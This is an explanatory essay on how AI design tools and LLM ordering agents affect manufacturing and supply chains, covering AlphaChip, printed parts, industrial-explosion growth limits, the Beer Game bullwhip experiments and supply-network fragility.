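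Releasing a new design costs money even if the design itself is nearly free. Suppose testing, paperwork and new fixtures cost $10,000 per release. A redesign that saves 50 cents a pump saves $2,600 a year, so it takes almost four years to pay for itself. Software might find a saving of that size every day, but a firm that released each one separately would lose money. It would do better to collect several improvements and release them together.

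### Fewer parts and fewer places to make them

A generated design can also merge several parts into one. If the pump needs ten parts, each independently in stock 90% of the time, the firm can build it about 35% of the time. If a single part with the same availability replaced all ten, the firm could build the pump 90% of the time and would have nine fewer parts to order.

At Divergent, a manufacturer in Los Angeles, customers supply digital requirements, and the company's system designs the structure, prints the metal parts and assembles them with robots. Wohlers Associates' *Additive Manufacturing and Artificial Intelligence Combine for an Automated Solution* describes the process as needing minimal human intervention. Divergent makes chassis and suspension parts for Bugatti's Tourbillon (*Bugatti Leverages Divergent to 3D Print Chassis and Suspension Parts*) and chassis components for McLaren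 (*McLaren Teams with Divergent for Advanced 3D Printing in Supercars*). In December, Divergent (2025) announced a 15-foot aircraft structure made of 26 printed parts. It had earlier combined several functions in single components for a small General Atomics drone (Divergent, 2025).

Printing makes redesign cheap because it needs no moulds. ASME's *3D Printing Meets High Performance in Czinger Hypercars* reports that this was Divergent's original aim, and a spokesperson told Janes that the system needs no design-specific tooling or fixtures. Suppose a mould costs $40,000 and each casting $10, while a printed part costs $50. Printing is cheaper below 1,000 parts and casting is cheaper above that. If the designer changes the shape every 500 parts, casting needs a new mould each time, so printing stays cheaper. Generated designs and printing therefore suit each other, mainly for expensive products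 made in small numbers.

The disadvantage is dependence on one type of machine. Divergent relied on at least six 12-laser printers of a single model, which it had helped to design, according to *General Atomics and Divergent Team Up to 3D Print Drones*. If the pump maker's merged part took six hours to print, one printer running day and night could make 28 a week, so the firm would need four printers to build 100 pumps a week. If one broke, it could build only 84. It might not be able to send the work to an ordinary foundry, because the part may have internal channels that a foundry can't cast. The firm would also buy metal powder, gas and laser repairs instead of castings and bolts.

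There is little independent evidence of how much these parts save. Divergent's spokesperson described the structures as lighter, stronger and cheaper. Lockheed Martin's *Scaling Innovation* also praises the system's speed, but Lockheed invested $25 million in Divergent in 2024. Orders from makers of supercars and weapons show that the parts can meet demanding requirements, but not that a printed bracket would be cheap enough for a water pump.

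### Google's chips and the argument over AlphaChip

AI-designed chips have changed purchasing less than printed chassis have, because the same chip plant usually makes the improved layout. But some of the most detailed evidence on AI design comes from chips.

Engineers designing a chip have to decide where to put its large blocks, such as areas of memory. Shorter wires between these blocks use less power and carry signals faster. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) reported that reinforcement learning could produce a layout in under six hours, whereas engineers needed months. In this method, which Google later named AlphaChip, a neural network places the large blocks on a grid one at a time, and another program then adds the small components. The network learns to improve a score based on the length of the wires, how densely the components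 are packed and how crowded the wiring is. It trains on layouts for 20 other sections of chips before it starts on a new one.

Google uses layouts designed by its AI system AlphaChip in production chips. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that three successive versions of Google's AI chip, the TPU, contain 10, 15 and 25 of these layouts, and that another processor contains seven. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the layouts also improved with each generation.

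Other researchers doubt that AlphaChip beats older methods. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) compares two evaluations and concludes that AlphaChip did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps mostly those that improve it.

Goldie and colleagues replied that Markov had co-written one of the two evaluations without disclosing it, and held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. They said the other evaluation had skipped the practice blocks, used far less computing power, stopped the training too early and tested older kinds of chips. They had their own interest in the outcome, since they had developed AlphaChip. They also described a blind test at Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 with three ties, and another 15 to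 1 with four ties. They didn't name the programs, because the licences prohibit public comparisons.

The academics behind the second evaluation then repeated it with Google's pre-trained network, twice the recommended amount of training and more modern designs. Their results are in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025):

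| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Best layout score, all methods | Simulated annealing in 6 of 9 cases, AlphaChip in 3 |
| Finished quality of large designs | Human experts better than AlphaChip in 5 of 6 cases |
| Total delay of late signals | AlphaChip better than simulated annealing in 6 of 9 cases |
| Computing for one large design | AlphaChip about 21,500 processor-hours, simulated annealing about 900 |

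This answers most of Google's objections. The academics still ran only half as many programs as Google to collect training experience, but they argue that this slows training without making the result worse. Kahng, like Markov, isn't neutral, since he was also the senior author of an earlier placement program that Google claimed to have beaten.

Both sides could be partly right. Google trained its network on its own chip blocks, which outsiders can't test, and the network may do better on similar blocks than on public designs. The production chips prove that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that simulated annealing would have done worse. A firm outside Google currently has little reason to choose AlphaChip over simulated annealing, which is cheaper.

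Goldie and colleagues recall that Google's TPU engineers also took a long time to trust the layouts enough to use them, even after the layouts scored better than human ones.

AlphaEvolve, another Google system, uses a language model to rewrite computer code and keeps the versions that do best in tests. In 2025 it proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the proposal had to pass checks that the circuit still calculated correctly, and that the chip's designers confirmed the change. Other software later in the design process independently found the same change, so the finished chip would probably have included it anyway.

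A year later the system had become a regular tool for TPU design, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. Google's announcement gives no figure for the power or space the circuit saves. Other companies have had general access to AlphaEvolve since July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

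### Where the loop slows down

The more designs a program generates, the more likely it is that an error in the simulation will let a weak one pass. Suppose a bracket must hold 1,000 newtons, the software proposes brackets that would break at 950, and the simulation's error has a standard deviation of 50 newtons. Each bracket has about a 16% chance of passing by mistake, so an engineer who tries only one will probably learn that it is too weak. A program that tries thirty, which takes half an hour at NASA's rate, has more than a 99% chance of passing at least one, if the errors are independent. The firm can require a larger safety margin, but that adds back some of the weight it wanted to save.

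Chip designers have a similar problem with scores. Cheng and colleagues compared the scores of 30 AlphaChip layouts with the quality of the finished designs. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.40 for wiring length but at most 0.09 for the two measures of signal delay. All 30 layouts had good scores, which tends to weaken any correlation. The result still matters because a program that searches for the best score spends most of its time choosing between good layouts.

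Physical tests catch many such errors, but some can't be done much faster. A pump that turns 3,000 times a minute can shake its bracket 50 times a second, so a test of ten million shakes at that rate takes about 56 hours. Testing how the metal corrodes in salt water may take months.

Rocket engines show how testing slows down as products get larger. LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, designs them with Noyron, software that contains rules from physics and engineering. In June 2024 one of its engines produced 5 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust in a test, as the test site's operator, AEL, confirmed in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024). Two later 20 kN engines went from specification to ignition in less than three weeks, without direct human design input, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*.

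Larger engines take much longer. Noyron can generate a new version of an engine in minutes, but a bigger engine needs a bigger printer and test stand. Metal printers with room for parts over 1.5 metres in every dimension have only recently matured, according to 3D ADEPT's *LEAP 71 to develop meganewton-class propulsion systems*. In March, Aspire Space (2026) announced that a 200 kN engine for its spacecraft, about a metre tall, had been printed in one piece, with a test firing planned for later in the year. LEAP 71 hopes to fire a 2,000 kN engine by 2029, according to TCT's *LEAP 71 commences two development tracks*.

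The engineers also need the test results to improve Noyron. In the 20 kN tests, temperatures and pressures fell within the expected ranges, and the company planned to use the data to improve how its engines start and shut down (*LEAP 71 Tests Two 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines in Weeks*). People wrote Noyron's rules, set the requirements, finished the printed parts and ran the tests. An engine that fires successfully still needs much more work before it is approved to carry a payload, because the manufacturer normally has to show that every copy will perform like the one it tested. Changing the printer or metal powder can mean repeating part of that work.

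Engineers can lose time on designs they don't understand. McClelland says that NASA's structures "look somewhat alien and weird". If an ordinary bracket cracks, an engineer can usually tell what each rib was for and thicken the right one. With a generated shape, the engineer may have to repeat the whole simulation to find out what to thicken. Circuits are easier because software can check that a new circuit produces the same outputs as the old one, even if nobody can explain how the new one works.

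Designers can also ask the AI for small changes to something they already understand. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) used AI agents to rewrite a program that lays out circuits on reconfigurable chips. The overall score improved by at most 2.7% across five test designs, and the longest signal delay fell by up to 9.8%. The gains were modest, but the code changes were short enough for a person to review.

### Factories that make equipment for factories

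The loop affects growth more when the product is factory equipment than when it is a component such as a pump bracket, because a better printer improves every part it makes.

Divergent has taken a step in this direction with its own metal printer, the Monolith One, which draws on its years of running other printers. According to *Divergent Builds America's Most Advanced Industrial Metal 3D Printer, Monolith One*, a Divergent press release in Steel Technology, six of these printers are working at the company's headquarters, and it plans to install 64 more at a second factory within 24 months. Robots have long helped build other robots at FANUC's factory in Japan. Google DeepMind says that Substrate used AlphaEvolve to run its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, several times faster. Divergent, FANUC and Substrate all still buy many essential components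 from other companies.

A simple calculation shows how fast equipment could multiply. Suppose a set of machines produces goods equal to its own value every two years, and its owner spends half of this output on more machines. The stock of machines then grows at 25% a year. If new machines start work immediately, the stock doubles in about 2.8 years (0.693 ÷ 0.25).

Now suppose that 5% of each new machine has to come from outside suppliers, whose output grows by only 3% a year, and that nothing can replace their parts. At the start these suppliers can make ten times as much as the machine builders need, so nobody notices a limit. The table starts with 100 machines and ignores wear:

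| Year | Machines | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25% |
| 10.5 (outside parts run short) | 1,370 | 25% |
| 20.5 | 5,360 | 8.6% |
| 30.5 | 10,750 | 5.8% |
| 50.5 | 27,830 | 4.1% |

Growth eventually falls to 3%, the rate at which the outside suppliers grow. Halving the outside share to 2.5% would delay the shortage by only about three years. To keep growing at 25%, the machine builders would have to reduce the share by about a fifth every year.

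*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a 1980 NASA summer study, proposed a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. It estimated that the factory could make roughly 90 to 96% of what it needed. The rest, including microelectronics, precision instruments and ball bearings, would come from Earth. These parts weigh little but are hard to make, so 5% of a machine's weight could account for much more than 5% of the difficulty of making it. Nobody has built a factory like this.

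Forethought, a research organisation, has popularised the idea that AI could set off an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories build more automated factories at an accelerating rate. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines build copies of themselves without people, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss a case for an economy that doubles every week, and how natural resources might limit growth.

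In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues that a fully automated US economy could double its output roughly every year. He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. For example, they show how much steel and electronics go into a given value of machinery. If labour costs nothing, the tables can be used to estimate how long the industries would take to produce a second copy of everything they use. Doubling every year would require equipment to produce its own value in about 17 months, even if owners reinvested all their output.

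Faster growth is possible in principle. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* estimates that humanity's economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, about every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. But three periods are too few to predict when a fourth will begin or how fast the economy will grow during it.

Critics can point to the parts that automated factories can't make. A comment on *The industrial explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes robots made of living tissue, partly because ordinary ones depend on "complicated worldwide supply chains". This dependence is also a problem for Binder's estimate, because his tables combine many products into each industry. They can show that the economy makes enough electronics overall, but not whether it makes enough of a particular chip. As with Ford's 10-cent parts, the chip's price doesn't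 show how much depends on it or how long it would take to build another factory for it.

In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier, that his result survives heavy regulation, and that competition makes it hard for anyone to choose slow growth. His strongest reply is that a fully automated economy has no outside suppliers stuck at 3%, because their factories are automated too. The 5% example therefore applies mainly to the transition, when only some firms have automated. But the transition could be long, since a new chip plant takes years to build and its more advanced machines depend on many specialised suppliers.

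Redesign could shorten the list of parts a factory has to buy. When a part becomes scarce, its price rises and firms have more reason to design products without it, which AI can help them do. The cases so far are only mildly encouraging. Divergent reduced an aircraft structure to 26 printed parts, and LEAP 71 reduced an engine to one, but each design required a large metal printer. These printers need lasers, optics and control chips, so the firms no longer need some suppliers but depend more on others.

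## Why ordering errors grow from firm to firm

A factory's suppliers use its orders to plan their own production. But orders usually vary more than the sales behind them, and the variation tends to grow at each firm further up the supply chain. Planners call this the bullwhip effect, because a flick of the wrist makes the far end of a whip swing widely. Human buyers and ordinary planning systems both cause it. AI agents can add to it, because the same agent may order different amounts in the same situation.

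### Four causes

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analysed four causes of the bullwhip effect in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. Their article for managers, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, describes how executives at Procter & Gamble examined the orders for Pampers nappies. Sales in shops fluctuated only moderately, and the executives were surprised by how much the distributors' orders varied.

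A firm can trigger any of the four causes by acting sensibly. One is shortage gaming, as in the earlier example of scarce chips. Another is batching. If the pump maker sells 100 repair kits a week but orders 400 every four weeks to save on delivery, its supplier gets one large order and then nothing for three weeks. Automation may weaken this cause. If software cuts the cost of placing an order from $100 to $1, the cheapest order size in the formula from the first section falls from 316 units to 32, although the firm must still pay for transport.

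Price changes also distort orders. Suppose the kit supplier takes $1 off the $20 price for one week. Keeping a kit in stock costs the pump maker about 7.7 cents a week, so it saves money by buying kits up to 13 weeks early. It orders about 1,300 kits and then none for three months. Software could make this worse because it can do the calculation for every discounted item, while a busy buyer might not.

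The remaining cause is forecasting. A firm that raises its forecast after a busy week orders enough to replace what it sold, plus extra to cover the higher sales it now expects.

### How much each firm adds

Suppose the pump maker forecasts demand for kits by averaging the past eight weeks of sales. Its target stock covers four weeks, as before. If plumbers buy 20 more kits than usual this week, the average rises by 2.5 and the target by 10, so the firm orders 30 more kits than usual, 20 to replace the extra sales and 10 to reach the higher target. Eight weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 10, and the firm orders 10 fewer kits than usual.

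Each order is therefore 1.5 times the latest week's sales minus 0.5 times the sales of eight weeks earlier. If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of the orders (the square of their standard deviation) is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 times the variance of sales. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of 20 kits, the orders have a standard deviation of about 32 kits.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, proved the general version:

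variance of orders ÷ variance of sales ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

L is the number of weeks the target covers, including the week between orders, and p is the number of weeks in the average. The result is a minimum because a firm adds further variation if it also recalculates its safety stock from recent sales.

The kit supplier then forecasts from the pump maker's orders, its own supplier forecasts from the kit supplier's orders, and so on. If all these firms have L = 4 and p = 8, the minimum multiplies by 2.5 at each one. If every firm instead forecasts from the plumbers' purchases, the lead times add up, so the fourth firm has an L of 16:

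| Orders placed by | Variance compared with sales, if each firm sees only the orders it receives | Variance compared with sales, if all firms see customer sales |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | at least 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Firm 2 | at least 6.3 times | 5 times |
| Firm 3 | at least 15.6 times | 8.5 times |
| Firm 4 | at least 39 times | 13 times |

Sharing sales data probably helps more than the table suggests. A direct calculation for these four firms gives about 83 instead of 39, because the second firm's customers no longer order independently from week to week. But even with shared data and identical forecasts, the variation grows at every step.

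The proof also assumes that firms can return unwanted goods for free, which allows negative orders. Chen and colleagues report that this made little difference in their simulations, but it could matter far upstream. The fourth firm's orders would average 100 kits with a standard deviation of at least 125, so if they followed a bell curve, about one in five would be negative. A real firm that couldn't return goods would order nothing in those cases, so the formula may overstate the swings there. Order swings also grow less from firm to firm if busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks.

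Halving L or doubling p reduces the minimum from 2.5 to about 1.6 for one firm, and from 39 to about 7 for four firms. But a firm that averages sales over 16 weeks takes longer to notice that demand has really changed. A firm that never changed its target would add no variation, but it would run short whenever sales grew.

The forecasting method also affects how much orders vary, and a more sophisticated method can make suppliers' work harder. Many planning systems use exponential smoothing, which gives recent weeks more weight than older ones. When it is set up to be as accurate as the eight-week average, it multiplies the variance of orders by at least 3.7 instead of 2.5. Software that also looks for a trend makes orders still more variable, even if demand has no trend.

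In *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, however, Chen and Samroengraja modelled a factory that supplies several shops and found that steadying the factory's orders does not necessarily lower the chain's total costs.

### AI agents play the Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise that lets people experience the bullwhip effect. According to *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), Jay Forrester of MIT developed it to explain puzzling swings in production at General Electric. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next firm upstream, and the factory decides how many to brew. The players can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees customer demand. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks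 to arrive. Each week, a firm pays $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case it owes its customer.

In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. Suppose the retailer assumes that next week's sales will match this week's and keeps four weeks of beer in stock or on order. When sales double, its target rises from 16 cases to 32, so it orders 24 cases, 8 to replace what it sold and 16 to reach the new target. If the wholesaler follows the same rule, it treats 24 cases as the new weekly demand, so its target rises from 16 to 96 and it orders 104. The next week the retailer orders only 8, and the wholesaler has far too much beer on the way. People often do even worse because they forget about beer they have already ordered.

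In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, published in May 2026, Long's team had an AI agent run each of the four firms. The agents used ordinary language models without special training. Each agent received only its own firm's records, such as stock, unfilled orders and the latest delivery, and chose how many cases to order. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams under the same conditions.

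The researchers also tested two kinds of help. One was to tell all four agents what customers had bought that week. The other was a budget cap, a limit on how much each agent could spend. These are the average costs for the whole chain over 20 weeks:

| Agents | No help | Customer demand shared | Budget cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
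| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

The student teams averaged 3,207, so the Qwen agents with both kinds of help cost 80% less. Older models did much worse than the students. GPT-4o mini averaged 7,093 without help, and Llama 3.3 averaged 11,743. (It isn't clear which Qwen model achieved the 80% saving, since the text names Qwen-3 4B and the table of results names Qwen2.5 3B. Both are small enough to run on a good laptop.)

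The 80% figure makes most of the students look worse than they were, because a few teams did very badly. The median of the 11 teams spent 1,735, which is less than GPT-5 mini's average without help. The best team spent 696, slightly less than the Qwen agents' average without help. The researchers had already excluded a team that spent 208,920. The agents' main advantage over people may therefore be avoiding disasters rather than planning better than a good team.

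The comparison also leaves out an ordinary order-up-to formula, which takes almost no computation. Long and colleagues noticed that the newer models often used this rule without being told to, while older ones often gave no coherent reason for their orders. Part of the progress may therefore be that language models now use a method that planning systems have used for decades.

### The same agents, different orders

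A good average can hide expensive failures. The team also ran each set of agents 30 times through a 25-week game, with the same customers and the same instructions. In the table below, relative spread is the standard deviation of the cost divided by its average:

| Who ordered | Average cost | Worst result | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
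| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Six student teams | 6,239 | 14,755 | about 90% |

The paper's text gives a range of 26 to 45% for the models, but this omits Llama 4. The student row comes from the paper's list of results, which gives an average of 6,739. The researchers excluded a seventh team on that list after it spent almost 80,000.

The students' results varied more than any model's, but the students were different people, while the agents and the task stayed the same from run to run. A firm that tested GPT-5 mini once and saw a cost of 3,000 could get 8,000 the next time, with no obvious mistake to correct.

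Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences the agent bullwhip. The ordinary bullwhip effect compares one firm's orders from week to week. The agent bullwhip compares its orders in the same week of different runs:

variance of a firm's orders across runs ÷ variance of its customer's orders across runs

A ratio above 1 means the differences grow as they pass upstream. If the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases in week 15 of three runs and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12, the wholesaler's orders are spread four times as widely, so the ratio of the variances is 16. The differences can also grow over time within one firm. A retailer that orders two extra cases in week 6 has more stock in week 9. This changes its next order, which then changes the wholesaler's stock.

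Both patterns appeared in the runs with Qwen-3 4B. The retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The agents also became less consistent as the game went on, even though they could see what their earlier decisions had cost.

To separate the customers' part in this from the agents' part, the researchers split the variance of an order in two:

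total variance = variance caused by demand + variance caused by the agents

The variation in orders caused by demand can be measured by averaging an agent's orders over many runs for each pattern of demand, then comparing those averages. If demand is kept the same in every run, any remaining differences in orders between runs come from the agents. In the simplest test, customers bought 4 cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, mostly upstream and late in the game, so the agents must have caused the differences.

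Small inconsistencies in an agent's decisions are enough to make ordering errors grow from firm to firm. Suppose an agent sets its stock target 5 cases too high one week and corrects it the next. It first orders 5 cases too many and then 5 too few, so one error disturbs two orders. In the paper's mathematical model, each firm therefore adds at least twice the variance of its own errors to the variance passed on from the firm downstream. Suppose customers want the same amount every week and each firm's errors have a standard deviation of 5 cases. The fourth firm's orders then have a standard deviation of at least 14 cases if no firm amplifies the variance it receives, and at least 36 if each firm multiplies that variance by 2.5.

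The model treats the errors as independent and assumes every firm follows an order-up-to rule, though real agents may not. Still, it shows why a supplier should care which software its customers use, because the variation from one erratic buyer keeps growing upstream even if every other firm orders with perfect consistency.

### Why voting didn't help

A common remedy for a language model's inconsistent answers is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. The researchers did this for every order, first with 10 answers and then with 100, but the orders differed about as much between runs as before, and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median answer gave similar results.

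Voting works when a model usually gets the right answer and sometimes makes a mistake. More votes don't give a model a consistent way of deciding if it lacks one. Long and colleagues found that the untrained agents made systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or ignoring beer that was already on its way, and such errors can recur even across a hundred votes.

That explains why voting didn't improve the orders, but not why they still differed from run to run. If the vote always gave the same result in the same situation, all 30 runs would have been identical. Presumably some votes were close. An agent might answer 8 cases 48 times and 12 cases 47 times, and 12 could easily win in the next run. Once the orders differ, the two runs have different stocks, so their later votes are about different situations.

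### Training and budget caps

The researchers had more success when they changed how the agents decide or limited what they could order. The table shows the results for Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game:

| Remedy | Average cost | Relative spread | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Budget cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Shared training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

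Shared training used a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization. A program simulated a group of Beer Games and, for each firm and week, compared the costs that followed an order with the costs at the same point in the other games. It then adjusted the language model to make orders that led to lower costs more likely. The decisions of all four firms trained a single model, and each firm then used its own copy. The agents trained on random demand, but the test used the standard jump from 4 cases to 8, so they hadn't just memorised the answer.

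The budget cap reduced average cost by 22% and needed no training. It made the agents about as consistent as training did, but it saved less money because it blocks bad orders without producing better ones. In the 20-week game the cap had saved the Qwen agents just 3%, perhaps because most of their extreme orders came later. Adding the cap to the trained agents helped only a little.

The researchers set the cap at twice what customers would buy over the whole game, but a real firm doesn't know its future sales. If demand tripled, a cap based on last year's sales would stop an agent from ordering beer that customers wanted. All four firms had caps, so the experiment doesn't show how much one firm gains by limiting only its own agent.

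The researchers then trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's costs and decisions. Average costs rose above those of the untrained agents, and extreme orders continued. Independent firms would naturally train their agents this way. A distributor can measure its own costs, but it rarely sees its customers' or suppliers' accounts.

Long and colleagues conclude that good training depends on cost information from the whole chain, but their results support a weaker claim. They tried rewarding agents for lowering the chain's total costs, but the best version, which is the one they report, rewarded each agent for lowering its own costs. The clearest difference is therefore that the successful training used one model that learned from all four positions, while the failed training used separate models that each learned from only one. The separate models may have had too few decisions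 to learn from, or may have struggled because their neighbours were changing their behaviour at the same time.

If that reading is right, independent firms could benefit without revealing their accounts, because the training used invented demand and simulated costs. A software vendor could train one model on every position in a simulated chain and sell copies to firms that share no data with one another. However, the simulation would have to resemble the real chain, and all the firms would depend on the same model.

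### What agents do with more information

The formula from Chen and colleagues suggests that suppliers should always benefit from seeing customer sales. Seeing the latest week's figure did cut the agents' costs, by 7% for Qwen and by 38% for the older GPT-4o mini. When the researchers added five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than with the latest figure alone. Data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

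*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* suggests the opposite. Agents using DeepSeek and GPT models played the Beer Game, knowing in advance that demand would vary randomly between 0 and 8 cases. They still caused a bullwhip effect, with order variance rising by 74 to 82%. But when they could see the stock and unfilled orders of all four firms, the median order variance fell from 18.7 to 11.1 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 13.9 to 11.9 with GPT-5. The two studies used different models, demand and measures of success, so it is hard to say why they disagree. A firm would have to test which data its own agents can use.

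The same study tested a simple rule that sets the stock target from average recent demand. The rule produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. This doesn't prove there was no effect, but it is another reason to let a formula set routine order quantities.

These simulations are weaker evidence about chains in which agents deal with people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine experiments on business decisions, including a Beer Game, with language models in place of the human participants. The models usually reproduced the main effect of each experiment, but not the spread or extremes of people's answers. Extreme decisions cause much of the damage in a supply chain, as the student teams show. A firm that used language models to stand in for its human customers could therefore badly misjudge how much safety stock it needs. Zhang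 and colleagues tested only models without built-in reasoning, so newer ones might imitate people better or worse.

Real supply chains are also more complicated than the Beer Game. A pump maker buys hundreds of parts from firms that also serve its competitors, while the game has one product, four firms in a line and, in its standard form, a single change in demand. The models Long's team tested are no longer current, and newer ones may order better, as they have in the vending-machine tests. But better average results wouldn't show that they order more consistently.

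A more recent test, *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason for doubt. It had an agent play only the retailer for 25 weeks, while the other three firms followed fixed formulas that the agent didn't know. It compared nine ways of setting up the agent, such as having it criticise its own answers or letting several copies discuss each order. Depending on the set-up, total costs ranged from 19,400 to 56,100 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 30,900 to 54,700 with GPT-4.1. Discussion between copies was the cheapest set-up with DeepSeek-V3 but the most expensive with GPT-4.1, so a firm that replaces its model may have to retest the whole set-up.

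## How failures spread among automated firms

A firm that stops producing can shut down its customers and its suppliers. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) describes how two strikes at General Motors parts plants in 1998 led 100 other parts plants and then 26 assembly plants to close. The company lost an estimated $2.83 billion in earnings. Automation could help firms respond to such failures, because software can look for another supplier within minutes. It could also make the failures worse if many firms depend on the same software and it fails.

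### From a small decline to a collapse

In Elliott and colleagues' model, each firm needs m customised inputs, such as a motor built to its own specification, and has n possible suppliers for each. Each supply link works with probability x, independently of the others, and can fail because of a late shipment or a misunderstood order. A firm can produce only if, for every input, at least one supplier can produce and has a working link to the firm.

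Suppose the pump maker needs motors and castings and has two suppliers for each, so m and n are both 2. If x is 0.90 and all four suppliers can produce, both motor links fail at once 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The firm therefore gets motors 99% of the time. The same is true of castings, so it gets both about 98% of the time. But the motor makers and foundries have suppliers too, so they can also produce only about 98% of the time. This lowers the pump maker's figure to 97.2%. Each further tier of suppliers lowers the figure by a smaller amount, until it settles at 96.6%.

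In a very deep network, the share of firms that can produce, r, solves

r = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

Here xr is the chance that a particular supplier delivers, and (1 − xr)ⁿ is the chance that all n suppliers of an input fail.

When each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each input, r is 86% at x = 0.85 and falls to 79% at x = 27/32, or about 0.844. Below that value, the only solution is r = 0, because firms at every tier are less reliable than their own suppliers. In a network with infinitely many tiers, production would drop straight from 79% to zero. Elliott and colleagues call this a precipice.

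Real supply chains end somewhere, so it helps to repeat the calculation for a limited number of tiers:

| Chance that a link works (x) | Firms that can produce, ten tiers | Firms that can produce, infinitely many tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 87% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 83% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 0% |

Ford's supply chain has up to ten tiers. At that depth, the share of working firms falls steeply as x drops but doesn't collapse all at once, and a network just past the threshold still works fairly well. Elliott and colleagues argue that their main results also hold at realistic depths. The table partly supports this, since lowering x from 0.90 to 0.80 stops more than half of the firms.

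The value of x below which production drops suddenly depends heavily on the product. A third customised input raises this threshold from 0.84 to 0.90, while a third supplier for each of two inputs lowers it to 0.65. With only one customised input there is no sudden drop, and 96% of firms could still produce at x = 0.84. There is also no sudden drop if firms can buy every input off the shelf from whichever suppliers have it in stock, and about 95% could then produce at x = 0.84. The danger therefore comes from needing several parts that only a few firms can make, such as a custom motor and a custom casting, and not from standard parts such as bolts.

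### Why firms don't move away from the edge

A firm can strengthen its supply links by visiting suppliers or checking odd instructions before they cause a mistake. It spends money on this only while it expects its own added profit to cover the cost. Its customers and their customers also benefit but don't share the cost, so firms as a group spend too little on this.

Firms also adjust their spending on supplier links to how reliable other firms are. At x = 0.90, the pump maker's second motor supplier fails to deliver only about 13% of the time, so the firm can usually still get motors when the first supplier fails. It can therefore save money by spending less on its links to both. At the edge, each supplier fails to deliver a third of the time, and strengthening a link slightly does nearly twice as much to keep the firm running as it does at x = 0.90. Firms therefore cut spending when the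 network is reliable and stop cutting as it nears the edge.

Elliott and colleagues show that this leaves networks almost exactly at the edge for a whole range of profit levels. Very profitable networks stay safely above it, and very unprofitable ones never start producing. The proof covers products with at least three customised inputs, while the result for two rests on numerical examples. A planner who controlled every firm would never choose the edge, because spending slightly more there would prevent a large loss.

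In the model, a small subsidy for maintaining links raises reliability in normal times but leaves the network close to collapse, because firms reduce their own spending by about as much as the subsidy adds. Only a large improvement moves the network out of danger. Software that checks suppliers' messages for mistakes might have the same effect as a small subsidy. If it saves the pump maker the cost of a supplier visit, the firm may keep the money rather than add a second check.

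Safe firms can also depend on unsafe ones. If one product is on the edge of collapse, so is every product that needs it, directly or through another part. A collapse can also make ordinary goods scarcer and more expensive, which pushes other networks closer to collapse.

### When suppliers fail for the same reason

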